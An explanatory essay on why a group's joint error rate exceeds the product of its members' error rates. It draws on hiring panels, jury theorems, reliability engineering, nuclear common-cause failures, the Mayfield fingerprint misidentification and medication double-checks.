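# Why the error rate of a group of decision-makers is not the product of its members' error rates

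## Three hirers and the figure of 1 in 125

Many organisations give groups decisions that one person could make. Courts use juries, some hospitals ask two doctors to read the same scan, and employers put candidates in front of several interviewers. One reason is that a colleague may catch what the first person missed. How much this improves accuracy depends on how often the group's members are wrong, how the group combines their verdicts, and whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

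Suppose that three hirers judge the same candidate, that each says yes or no, and that each is wrong one time in five. Multiplying their error rates gives 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125, which is the chance that all three are wrong at once if their mistakes are independent. The group's error rate can be higher, because the group can be wrong even when some of its members are right.

In *Hiring and collective intelligence*, Riehle (2005) argued that the combined votes of several interviewers usually beat the judgement of any one of them, however expert, so long as they bring different knowledge and backgrounds and no interviewer's impression influences the next. He compared this to a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, where the average of many guesses lands close to the truth. Some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. A wrong vote to hire can't be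 cancelled that way. The other hirers can only outvote it, and whether they do depends on how the firm counts votes.

### Terms

A decision-maker's **error rate** is the share of cases they judge wrongly, here 0.2. A hirer's error is either a **false hire**, accepting a candidate the firm should have rejected, or a **false rejection**, rejecting one it should have accepted. The textbook chapter *10.8 The Importance of Selection Decisions*, from eCampusOntario, calls these a "hired failure" and a "not-hired success". Outside hiring, they are usually called a false positive and a false negative.

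An error rate of one in five is ambiguous unless it is clear which candidates are being counted. In *Are two interviewers better than one?*, Fifić and Gigerenzer (2014) consider an interviewer who must pick the best 10 of 100 candidates and picks 8 of them, plus 2 weaker candidates. This interviewer wrongly rejects 20% of the best candidates but wrongly accepts only 2 of the remaining 90, and so misjudges 4 of the 100 candidates. The running example avoids this ambiguity by assuming that each hirer misjudges one in five of the suitable candidates and one in five of the unsuitable ones.

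A **joint error** occurs when every member of the group errs on the same case. Errors are **independent** when knowing that one member erred does not change the chance that another did. The **error correlation**, written ρ, is the correlation between two members' scores over many cases, where a wrong verdict scores 1 and a right one scores 0. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. A **shared cause** is anything that makes several members err on the same case, such as a misleading CV that they have all read. The **voting rule** turns the separate verdicts into a decision. For example, a firm may require a yes from all three hirers, from a majority, or from just one.

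### What the voting rule does to the figure

If the three hirers' errors are independent and they assess 1,000 candidates, then on average all three are right about 512 of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Exactly one hirer is wrong about 384, exactly two are wrong about 96, and all three are wrong about 8, or 1 in 125.

If the majority decides, the group errs whenever two or three members do. This happens for 96 + 8 = 104 candidates in 1,000 (3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104). The group makes about half as many errors as one hirer, who would misjudge 200, but thirteen times as many as the 8 obtained by multiplying the three members' error rates.

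The other two rules treat suitable and unsuitable candidates differently. If all three hirers must say yes, an unsuitable candidate gets in only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. A suitable candidate is rejected if even one hirer is wrong, which happens 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). If one yes is enough, an unsuitable candidate gets in 48.8% of the time and a suitable candidate is rejected 0.8% of the time.

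| Voting rule | False hires, as a share of unsuitable candidates | False rejections, as a share of suitable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All must say yes | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Majority decides | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| One yes is enough | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A firm that hires only when all three hirers say yes can therefore reach an error rate of 1 in 125, but only on unsuitable candidates, and it will reject almost half of the suitable ones. If half of all candidates are suitable, the panel misjudges 24.8% of candidates, more than a single hirer would. The panel makes fewer mistakes than a single hirer only if fewer than 40% of candidates are suitable.

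A panel could also refuse to decide until everyone agrees, in either direction. Google's *Hire by committee* describes committees that usually work by consensus and may put a candidate on hold to gather more information. Three independent hirers under such a rule would reach a wrong verdict on 8 candidates in 1,000, a right one on 512, and no verdict on 480. Among the candidates they settle, the error rate is 8 in 520, or 1 in 65, and somebody still has to do something about the 480. (A real committee talks before it decides, so its members' verdicts are no longer separate.)

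Engineers do the same calculations for machines. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, describes "series" systems, which fail as soon as one component fails, "parallel" systems, which fail only when every component has failed, and "r out of n" systems, which work as long as any r of their n components do. With three components that each have a 20% chance of failing, the series system fails 48.8% of the time, the parallel system 0.8%, and a system that needs two of the three 10.4%. The handbook lists independent failures among the assumptions of each model. These components can fail in only one way, but a hirer can either accept an unsuitable candidate or reject a suitable one. A panel that needs three yeses therefore accepts an unsuitable candidate only if all three hirers err, like a parallel system, but rejects a suitable one if any hirer errs,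 like a series system.

The error rate of a real group can be close to the majority figure and far from the product. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Improve Hiring* describes an experiment in which single reviewers picked the weaker of two candidates about 16% of the time, and groups of three did so 6% of the time. Cubing 0.16 gives 0.4%, while the majority formula gives 6.9%.

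### When one error makes another more likely

Choosing the right voting rule repairs only one fault in the multiplication. The other is the assumption of independence, and it can fail whatever the rule. The general formula for a joint error is the chain rule of probability:

P(all three err) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first did) × P(third errs, given that both others did)

The probability that three hirers all err on a candidate is the first hirer's error rate, times the second's error rate when the first errs, times the third's error rate when both others err. Calculating this as 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125, assumes that the last two factors are also 0.2, meaning that hirers are no more or less likely to err when their colleagues do. At the opposite extreme, both factors are 1. The hirers then err on exactly the same candidates, the joint error rate is 0.2 × 1 × 1 =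 0.2, and the group is no better than one hirer under any voting rule. The individual error rates alone do not determine the joint error rate, which could even be zero if each hirer were wrong about a different fifth of the candidates.

The factors can rise even if no hirer copies another. Suppose that one candidate in five is hard to judge, say because they interview far better or far worse than they work. Each hirer is wrong about 60% of the hard candidates and 10% of the others, so each hirer's overall error rate is still 0.2 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the hirers' errors are independent within each group of candidates, any two hirers are both wrong about 8% of all candidates, and all three are wrong about 4.4%. Once one hirer has erred, the candidate is more likely to be a hard one, so the second hirer's chance of error rises from 20% to 40%. After two errors, the third hirer's chance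 is 55%. The chain rule then gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.044.

For hirers with an error rate of 0.2, the chance that the second errs given that the first did is 0.2 + 0.8ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A chance of 40% therefore means a correlation of only 0.25. Even with a correlation this low, the three hirers' joint error rate here is five and a half times the product of their individual rates. The correlation alone does not determine the joint error rate of three people, because it describes only pairs, and the last factor in the chain rule is the chance that the third errs given that the first two did.

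| | Independent errors | One candidate in five is hard | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three err | 0.8% | 4.4% | 20% |
| At least two err | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| At least one errs | 48.8% | 40.4% | 20% |

The bottom row falls as the others rise. When every member must say yes, overlapping errors make a panel more likely to hire unsuitable candidates but less likely to reject suitable ones over one member's mistaken no.

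The best-known misuse of the product came in the trial of Sally Clark, whom an English court convicted of murdering her two infant sons. A medical expert had taken an estimate of how often sudden infant death syndrome strikes a family like hers and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because it assumed that deaths within a family are independent. Nobody had shown this, and unknown genetic or environmental factors could well make a second death much more likely than the first. The letter also objected that some press reports took the figure as the chance that the deaths were accidental, when the jury needed to compare two unlikely explanations, double natural death and double murder. Even a correct probability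 of two natural deaths would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, just as a correct joint error rate may not be the error rate of the panel.

Later figures show how much the factors can rise. Medical Brief, a health news site, reported that in British families between 2000 and 2015, the rate for later babies was nearly 4 per 1,000 births after one sudden unexpected infant death and 115 per 1,000 after two. The national rate of unexplained infant deaths was 0.31 per 1,000 in 2016. The rate after two deaths is imprecise because it rests on three deaths in 26 families, and the causes of the first deaths in these families ranged from medical conditions to probable murder. The evidence for an increase is stronger, since *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, a study of more than 2.6 million Danish births from 1978 to 2016, also found a higher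 rate among siblings than in the general population.

### Three interviewers in one firm, or three firms

The example of the three hirers fits two situations. In one, the hirers work for the same firm and their verdicts are combined into a single decision. Fifić and Gigerenzer describe a consulting firm that had about 10,000 applications a year for just over 100 posts. It invited about 500 applicants to interview, had three interviewers see each of them, dropped about half, and sent the rest to three other interviewers. The interviewers then met to vote, and the firm made offers to the candidates with the most votes. In this situation somebody chooses a voting rule, and the group's error rate is the firm's error rate.

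Colleagues in one firm also share many causes of error. Fifić and Gigerenzer call two interviewers "homogeneous" if one identifies every good candidate the other does, and they expect this where everyone has learned to look for similar cues. Heaton (2016), in *Randomness-Driven Recruiting*, separates slips that vary with the interviewer, such as missing a flash of brilliance, from mistakes in deciding which skills the company needs and how its interviews test for them. He worries about a firm repeating one mistake across many candidates. The same mistake also links the errors of a single candidate's interviewers, because three people who score the wrong skill will tend to be wrong together even if they work carefully and separately.

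In the other situation, one applicant applies to three separate firms. The firms don't vote together, so each keeps its own error rate of 20%. The applicant needs only one yes, so a suitable applicant is left without an offer only if all three firms make an error. Multiplying the three error rates gives the probability of this, 1 in 125, provided that the firms' errors are independent.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) turned that question into a measure. They apply it to algorithms, but it works equally for human decision-makers. The measure is the rate at which all the decision-makers fail the same person, divided by the product of their individual failure rates. A result of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the failures were independent. For three hirers who are each wrong a fifth of the time, the measure is 5.5 in the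 example with hard candidates and can reach 25 if their errors are identical.

Firms' records show whom they rejected but seldom whom they should have rejected, so researchers often count rejections instead of errors. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) compare how often one applicant is rejected by all of firms X, Y and Z with how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, are all rejected. The rate of rejection by every firm exceeded that baseline where one vendor's algorithms did the screening, but matched it in data from 108 large US employers.

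Such an excess can arise without shared mistakes. Suppose that half of all applicants are suitable and that three firms err independently, each with an error rate of 0.2. Each firm then rejects half of its applicants, so the baseline for three rejections is 0.5³, or 12.5%. In fact, all three firms reject 26% of applicants, because they are usually right about the same unsuitable people. Only 0.4% of all applicants are suitable and rejected by all three.

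*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms competing for applicants need not all reject the same person, even if they use the same algorithm, because each chooses from a different pool of remaining candidates. An applicant who ranks eleventh is rejected by a firm with ten posts, but may come first on the next firm's list once the top ten have taken jobs. If every firm instead hires everyone who scores above one fixed mark, a shared algorithm does make an applicant more likely to find no job at all.

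## 1785 to 1956: theories in which errors are independent

The majority calculation for three hirers is a small case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Siméon-Denis Poisson recalled in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* (1835) that Condorcet wrote his book on majority decisions at the request of the minister Turgot, who hoped that probability theory could help public administration. Poisson was one of several French mathematicians who later applied Condorcet's approach to the courts.

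### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is objectively right. *Jury Theorems*, a modern survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, lists two further assumptions: the members' votes are independent, and every member has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the majority's error rate approaches zero as the group grows.

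If each member has the error rate e and the number of members, n, is odd, the majority's error rate is the probability that more than half of them err:

P(majority errs) = sum of C(n, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k members who could be the ones in error. For hirers who are wrong one time in five, the formula gives these results:

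| Independent hirers | Majority is wrong | All are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 1 in 125 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 1 in 78,125 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 1 in 1,953,125 |

A firm that decides by majority would need thirteen such hirers to bring its error rate below 1 in 125.

To see why larger panels do better, suppose two more hirers join the panel of three. They can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. Out of 1,000 candidates, the first three reach a wrong verdict by two to one on 96. The newcomers are both right on about 64% of these, so they correct about 61 errors. The first three reach a right verdict by two to one on 384, and the newcomers are both wrong on about 4% of these, which adds about 15 errors. The total number of errors falls from 104 to 58. For a panel of any odd size, a new pair corrects (1 − e)/e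 errors for each one it adds, or four here. If e is above one half, this ratio is below 1 and every new pair makes the group worse.

The assumption that all members are equally accurate also matters. When accuracy varies, a majority of three judges can be less reliable than the best of them, even if each is right more than half the time. If one judge errs in 10% of cases and the other two in 40%, the majority errs in 20.8%, because the two weaker judges can outvote the best one. The mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843) that the majority would always be more reliable than the best judge, but his own formula shows otherwise. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that a growing group can end up no better than a coin toss if the accuracy of each new member falls quickly enough towards one half.

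### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Condorcet's formula gives the chance, before anyone has voted, that a panel will err. A firm that has just received three yeses needs to know the chance that this candidate is unsuitable, which is the share of candidates with three yeses who are unsuitable. The joint error rate of 0.8% is instead the share of unsuitable candidates who get three yeses.

If suitable and unsuitable candidates are equally common, the share of unanimous hires who are unsuitable is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.512), the same 1 in 65 as for a panel that decides only when everyone agrees. If nine candidates in ten are unsuitable, all three hirers wrongly say yes to 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.72% of all candidates and rightly say yes to 0.1 × 0.512 = 5.12%, so about 12% of unanimous hires are unsuitable. If 99 in 100 candidates are unsuitable, 61% of unanimous hires are. The hirers are equally accurate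 in all three cases, and their three yeses always multiply the odds that a candidate is suitable by 64 (0.512 / 0.008), but the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

A split vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous vote of the same group. If both kinds of candidate are equally common, a verdict reached by a margin of i votes is wrong with probability eⁱ / (eⁱ + (1 − e)ⁱ), according to a formula of Condorcet's that Cournot repeats. For a given e, only the margin matters, so a two-to-one verdict is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single hirer's, and a seven-to-five verdict is as reliable as a two-to-zero one.

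Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading probability theorist of the early nineteenth century, rejected this. A tribunal that convicts by 112 to 100 has the same margin as a unanimous jury of twelve, but its hundred votes for acquittal suggest that the evidence is weak. Laplace therefore treated the judges' accuracy as unknown, with every value between one half and 1 equally likely, and inferred it from the split. His method gives an error probability of nearly 1 in 5 for the divided tribunal and 1 in 8,192 for the jury. For three unanimous hirers of unknown accuracy, it would give 1 in 16.

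In effect, Laplace let the strength of the evidence in a case affect all the judges at once. He also warned that unanimity is a sign of strong evidence only if passions or common prejudices don't sway all the judges, but he left these shared influences out of his formula.

### Poisson and the French juries

Condorcet and Laplace had no court statistics and had to assume values for their calculations. The French government published yearly counts of trials and verdicts starting with the judicial year 1825, and Poisson used them to estimate the probability that a juror votes correctly and the share of accused people who are guilty. Between 1825 and 1830, juries of twelve convicted 61% of the accused. They convicted 7% of the accused by seven votes to five, the narrowest majority the law allowed.

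Poisson found that a juror was right a little less than three quarters of the time and that 64% of the accused were guilty. These values reproduce both counts. If jurors err independently a quarter of the time, at least seven of twelve vote to convict 94.6% of the guilty and 1.4% of the innocent, so 61% of the accused are convicted (0.64 × 0.946 + 0.36 × 0.014 = 0.61). Under the same assumptions, a conviction by seven to five would be wrong about 6% of the time.

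Laplace's method gave nearly two in seven for the same figure. Poisson objected that the method left out the base rate, since a person who reaches trial has already been arrested and indicted, and is more likely guilty than not. He also objected that it would give the same answer whatever class of people the jurors came from.

Poisson called a defendant "guilty" if the evidence was strong enough to make a conviction necessary for public safety. His error rates therefore measure how often jurors misjudged whether the evidence met that standard. The share of convicts who were innocent is a different quantity, which he thought was smaller.

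In 1831, a new law required eight votes for a conviction. The conviction rate fell from 61% to 54%, a drop equal to the 7% of defendants whom juries had previously convicted by seven to five. Poisson's *Note sur le calcul des probabilités* (1836) presented this as a striking example of regularity in human affairs. The match shows that juries voted much as they had before, but it is not evidence that jurors' errors were independent, because the subtraction would work however the errors were related. The earlier figures did not test independence either, because a model with two unknowns fits any two counts perfectly if a solution exists.

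A count of unanimous votes could have tested the assumption of independence. Poisson's values imply that twelve jurors who voted separately would all agree in only about 3% of trials. But French juries reported only whether a conviction rested on the narrowest majority, and English juries had to be unanimous, so they talked until they agreed. Poisson suspected that some English jurors gave up their own opinion.

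Other mathematicians objected to these calculations. After Poisson read his note to the Academy of Sciences, Louis Poinsot called them "a kind of aberration of the mind" because they treated people as dice with some faces for truth and others for error. Bienaymé made a narrower objection in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* (1838). He argued that jurors take more care before voting to convict than before voting to acquit, so their chance of error differs between guilty and innocent defendants. Laplace's formula used a single accuracy for both, and Bienaymé thought the published statistics were too few to estimate all the quantities a better formula would need.

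### Judges swayed by the same causes

Oscar Sheynin, who translated Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), remarks that Poisson never mentioned dependence between the decisions of jurors or judges. Poisson did consider courts influenced by political passion, such as the tribunals of the French Revolution. His equations have two solutions, because the conviction figures would be the same if 36% of the accused were guilty and jurors were right only a quarter of the time. He chose the solution in which jurors are usually right for ordinary courts, and the one in which they are usually wrong for courts ruled by passion. In his theory, a shared passion raises every juror's error rate but leaves their errors independent.

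Cournot wrote that everyone who had written on the subject before him had tacitly assumed that judges' errors were independent. He accepted the assumption for causes that affect one judge at a time, such as health, attention or personal prejudice. But he recognised that judges' errors also have shared causes, which influence everyone who learns of the case.

Cournot proposed ways to check for this. When the truth comes out later, as it does for weather forecasts, one can use a long record to measure how often each forecaster is right and how often two of them agree, then compare that agreement with the rate expected if their errors were independent. Courts have no such record of the right answers, so he worked from the votes alone. If three judges each have an error rate of e and their errors are independent, they all agree in (1 − e)³ + e³ of cases, which is 52% if e is 0.2. A statistician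 who knows only that they agree in 52% of cases can solve the equation for e. With four judges there are more equations than unknowns, so the votes give two separate estimates of each judge's accuracy. If the estimates conflict, the errors aren't independent.

He also proved that if judges share causes of error, assuming independence makes them look more accurate than they are. In the earlier example, where one candidate in five is hard to judge, the three hirers agree on 64% of candidates. Anyone who assumed independence would infer that each hirer is wrong 13.9% of the time and the majority 5.3%. The true figures are 20% and 15.2%.

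Cournot's remedy was to sort cases into categories until the judges' errors within each were independent. In the example, sorting the candidates into hard and easy ones raises the estimate of each hirer's error rate from 13.9% to 16%, which is still too low. The hirers are right about only 40% of the hard candidates, but Cournot's method gives 60%, because hirers who were right that often would agree just as much.

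Cournot tried the remedy on French criminal trials from 1836 to 1840, which he divided into trials for crimes against persons and trials for crimes against property. The estimated accuracy of a juror barely changed, from 0.816 to 0.814. With only two categories, each could still contain both clear and misleading cases, so this is weak evidence that jurors erred independently. Cournot conceded that for some innocent people a conviction might be almost certain, and that court statistics couldn't reveal this.

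In 1854, the English logician George Boole proved that records of agreement can't by themselves show how often anyone is right. A court whose members always agree could be right every time or wrong every time, and its voting record would look the same. Finding out how often the members are right requires either outside evidence of the truth or an assumption about how their errors are related. Boole called independence a doubtful assumption but thought that it or some substitute was necessary. He didn't examine what makes judges err together, and he expected different reasonable assumptions to give similar results. But for the hirers with hard candidates, two such assumptions give majority error rates of 5.3% and 15.2% from the same votes.

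### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers contained thousands of parts that sometimes failed, which gave engineers a practical reason to study the same mathematics. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building a reliable machine out of unreliable components. The simplest version does each step of a calculation three times and feeds the results to a component that outputs the majority result.

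That component can fail too. If each input is wrong with probability e, the component reverses the majority with probability f, and all these errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability

f + (1 − 2f) × (3e² − 2e³)

For three hirers and a clerk who records the opposite of their decision one time in a hundred, this gives 11.2% instead of 10.4%. When such votes follow one another through a long calculation, the error rate settles just above f if f is small. If f is more than one sixth, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. To get below f, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires and took the value that the great majority of them carried as the signal.

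Edward Moore and Claude Shannon published a similar result for relays in the same year. A relay is a switch that closes when current flows through its coil. It can stay open when it should close or close when it should stay open, much as a hirer can make a false rejection or a false hire. As with the voting rules, putting relays in series or in parallel makes one of these failures rarer and the other more common. Moore and Shannon combined the two arrangements.

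Suppose a relay has a 20% chance of staying open when it should close and a 20% chance of closing when it should stay open. Connecting two parallel pairs of these relays in series reduces the failure rates to 7.8% and 13.0%. Replacing each of the four relays with a copy of the whole circuit takes sixteen relays and reduces the rates to 1.2% and 5.9%. Moore and Shannon showed that circuits of this kind can reach any desired reliability, however poor the relays, as long as a relay is more likely to be closed when it should be than when it shouldn't. Four hirers could copy the smaller circuit by splitting into two pairs and accepting a candidate who gets at least one yes from each pair.

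All these results require independent failures, which are more plausible for relays than for people. A worn relay fails because of dirt on its own contacts or a weak spring, and neither has much effect on the relay beside it. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so the same evidence can mislead many of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Most jurors who watch the video carefully will be wrong, and a larger jury will be more likely to convict. Classical theory does not cover such a case, although later jury theorems allow for correlated votes.

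Machines can have shared causes of failure as well. A power cut can stop every relay in a cabinet. Cournot had already noted that a fire destroying a whole town upsets the calculations of an insurer who treats each house as a separate risk. An engineer can reduce the danger by giving the relays separate power supplies, and an insurer by covering houses in many towns. A firm can give its hirers different tests and different documents, but they still have to judge the same candidate.

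## From 1975: one person checking another's work

An organisation can have one person do a job and another check it, instead of asking several people to vote. A mistake then gets through only if the first person makes it and the second misses it. If a nurse prepares one dose in 100 wrongly and a colleague misses one wrong dose in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one wrong dose in 10,000. If the two people's errors were independent, this product would be the correct error rate for a check, though not for a majority vote. Nuclear engineers relied on the same reasoning for backup equipment, and in the mid-1970s they began to correct it.

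### Common-cause failures

A nuclear plant has spare pumps and power supplies so that one breakdown doesn't leave the reactor without cooling. If each of three pumps fails to start one time in 1,000, multiplying those rates gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks. The flame ignited the sealing material around some electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once. In lecture notes on dependent failures, Zio (2025) cites this fire as an example of a common-cause failure, meaning several failures that result directly from one shared cause. He warns that analysts who leave out such failures can grossly underestimate the risk.

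The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, the same year. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes it as the first guideline on how to model these failures. The study's analysts didn't treat successive human errors as independent either, because multiplying their probabilities can give unrealistically small results.

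Also in 1975, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from common causes, which make every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical common causes. If β is 10%, all three pumps fail together one time in 10,000 (0.1 × 1/1,000), which is 100,000 times as often as the product of their failure rates would imply. A fourth pump would make the product a thousand times smaller but leave the 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The version in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, ignores the chance that several components fail independently at the same time, which for the three pumps is less than one in a billion.

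Hirers err far more often than pumps fail, so the chance that they all err by coincidence still matters. If 10% of each hirer's errors have a cause that misleads all three, they err together on 2% of candidates because of a common cause and on another 0.6% by coincidence. That is about 1 candidate in 38, instead of the 1 in 125 expected if their errors were independent. The majority's error rate rises only from 10.4% to 10.7%, because most wrong majorities consist of two hirers who err separately. A rare common cause therefore raises the error rate much more in a system that relies on at least one person catching each error than in a majority vote.

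The model assumes that a common cause disables either all the components or none, so it can't represent a technician who miscalibrates two of three gauges. Later models give separate shares to causes that disable two components, three components and so on. Plant operators can estimate these shares from pooled records of past failures.

### Dependence levels for people

Zio distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's failure puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America. Both have equivalents among people. The same misleading evidence can fool two people separately, or the first person's mistake can mislead the second.

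The best-known attempt to put numbers on this is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC. The final edition of 1983 has five levels of dependence between one task and the next, each with a formula for the chance that the second person errs after the first has erred. In these formulas, N is the error rate that the second person would have if the first person's error made no difference.

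| Dependence | Chance of erring after an error | Same chance if N = 0.2 | Equivalent ρ | All three hirers err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0 | 1 in 125 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 0.05 | 1 in 87 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 0.14 | 1 in 51 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 0.5 | 1 in 14 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 in 5 |

The figures in the last column come from applying the formula twice, taking the three hirers in sequence. With high dependence, the first hirer errs 20% of the time, the second errs in 60% of those cases, and the third errs in 60% of the cases where the first two both erred, so all three err 7.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072). This assumes that the third hirer's chance of error depends only on what the second did. In the earlier example with hard candidates, by contrast, each further error made the next one more likely.

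Each formula moves N a fixed fraction of the way towards 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. If everyone has the same error rate, this fraction is the error correlation ρ.

Even low dependence greatly increases the joint error rate when people are very accurate. Suppose that an operator and a checker each err one time in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint error in a million. With low dependence, the checker misses about 5% of the operator's errors, so a joint error occurs about one time in 20,000. With high dependence, it occurs about one time in 2,000. A better checker would hardly improve these figures, because under the formulas the chance of a second error is always at least 5% at low dependence and 50% at high.

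Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by expert judgement, as reasonable points between independence and certainty, rather than fitting them to records of paired errors. Analysts also use judgement to choose a level, considering, for example, how close together in time and place the two people work. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels don't consistently cover the range of possible dependence. The hirers with hard candidates fall between two levels. After one of them errs, the next errs 40% of the time, and the nearest levels give 31% and 60%. Herberger and Boring also discuss negative dependence, in which one person's error makes the next person more likely to succeed, as might happen if the error set off an alarm.

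In newer guidance, the NRC asks analysts to begin with how two human failures are related, then work out how the first changes the conditions under which the second person acts. This gives analysts a reason for their choice but leaves them to estimate the size of the effect. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, still call dependence between human actions a critical source of uncertainty. The table is therefore best read as a range of plausible answers for three hirers, and choosing a row requires evidence about the people and the task.

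### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from a bag of detonators, and the FBI's laboratory attributed one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes how this happened. A computer searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 candidates. One examiner compared them with the print from Madrid and concluded that it was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

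In April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory told them it was "absolutely confident" and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Meanwhile, the Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

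Four experienced examiners had made the same error, and the print itself was a strong shared cause. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* reports that as many as ten details were in similar positions on Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers. Moses had never seen or read of two people whose prints shared even eight. The computer search had made such a coincidence much more likely, because it looks for the stored prints that most resemble the one in question. Daoud wasn't in the database, and when the true source is missing, the search returns the wrong people who are hardest to rule out. A member of a certification board told the inspector general that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years, and all but one had started with a computer search.

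The examiners also reasoned backwards. After finding the real similarities, they looked at clear details in Mayfield's stored print and began to see them in blurred parts of the print from Madrid. Five of the details they marked in the Madrid print didn't exist on Daoud's finger. The first examiner had marked none of the five before he saw Mayfield's print.

It is harder to say whether the second examiner erred because he knew the first one's verdict. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought this knowledge had "tainted" the later examinations, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. The second examiner declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning, but colleagues described him as independent-minded, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for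 the other two had biased his own review, but he wasn't the official verifier and hadn't done a full examination.

The inspector general gave weight to Moses's agreement because Moses had no FBI colleagues to offend. But the court had asked him to review the FBI's identification, so he already knew its conclusion. He later recalled that the eight matching details were the point where "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error is good evidence that the mistake didn't require pressure from colleagues, but it doesn't rule out that knowing the FBI's conclusion influenced him.

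The laboratory's general record was more worrying than the evidence about this verifier. The unit chief had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking his post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The inspector general thought this could mean either that examiners are especially careful when they know someone will check their work, or that the verifiers were catching very little.

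### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide more data than fingerprint laboratories, because nurses often check each other's work before giving a drug. In an independent double check, the second nurse identifies the patient, drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what to expect, for example because the first has said, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

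*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison of single checking, with 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses, and double checking, with 2.12. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference was large enough to matter clinically. If the first nurse was equally careful under both systems, the second let through about 71% of the first's errors (2.12 / 2.98), which is more than the roughly 50% that the handbook's formula for high dependence would give for people who rarely err.

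Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks were independent. Errors were no less frequent or serious for doses with a primed double check than for doses with a single check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

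Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose that no rule required them to check. This may be because a nurse who asks for help with a doubtful dose gets a more attentive check than one following a routine. But the researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so the doses or the nurses who asked for help may have differed in other ways. The 36 independent checks were too few to show how well independent checking works.

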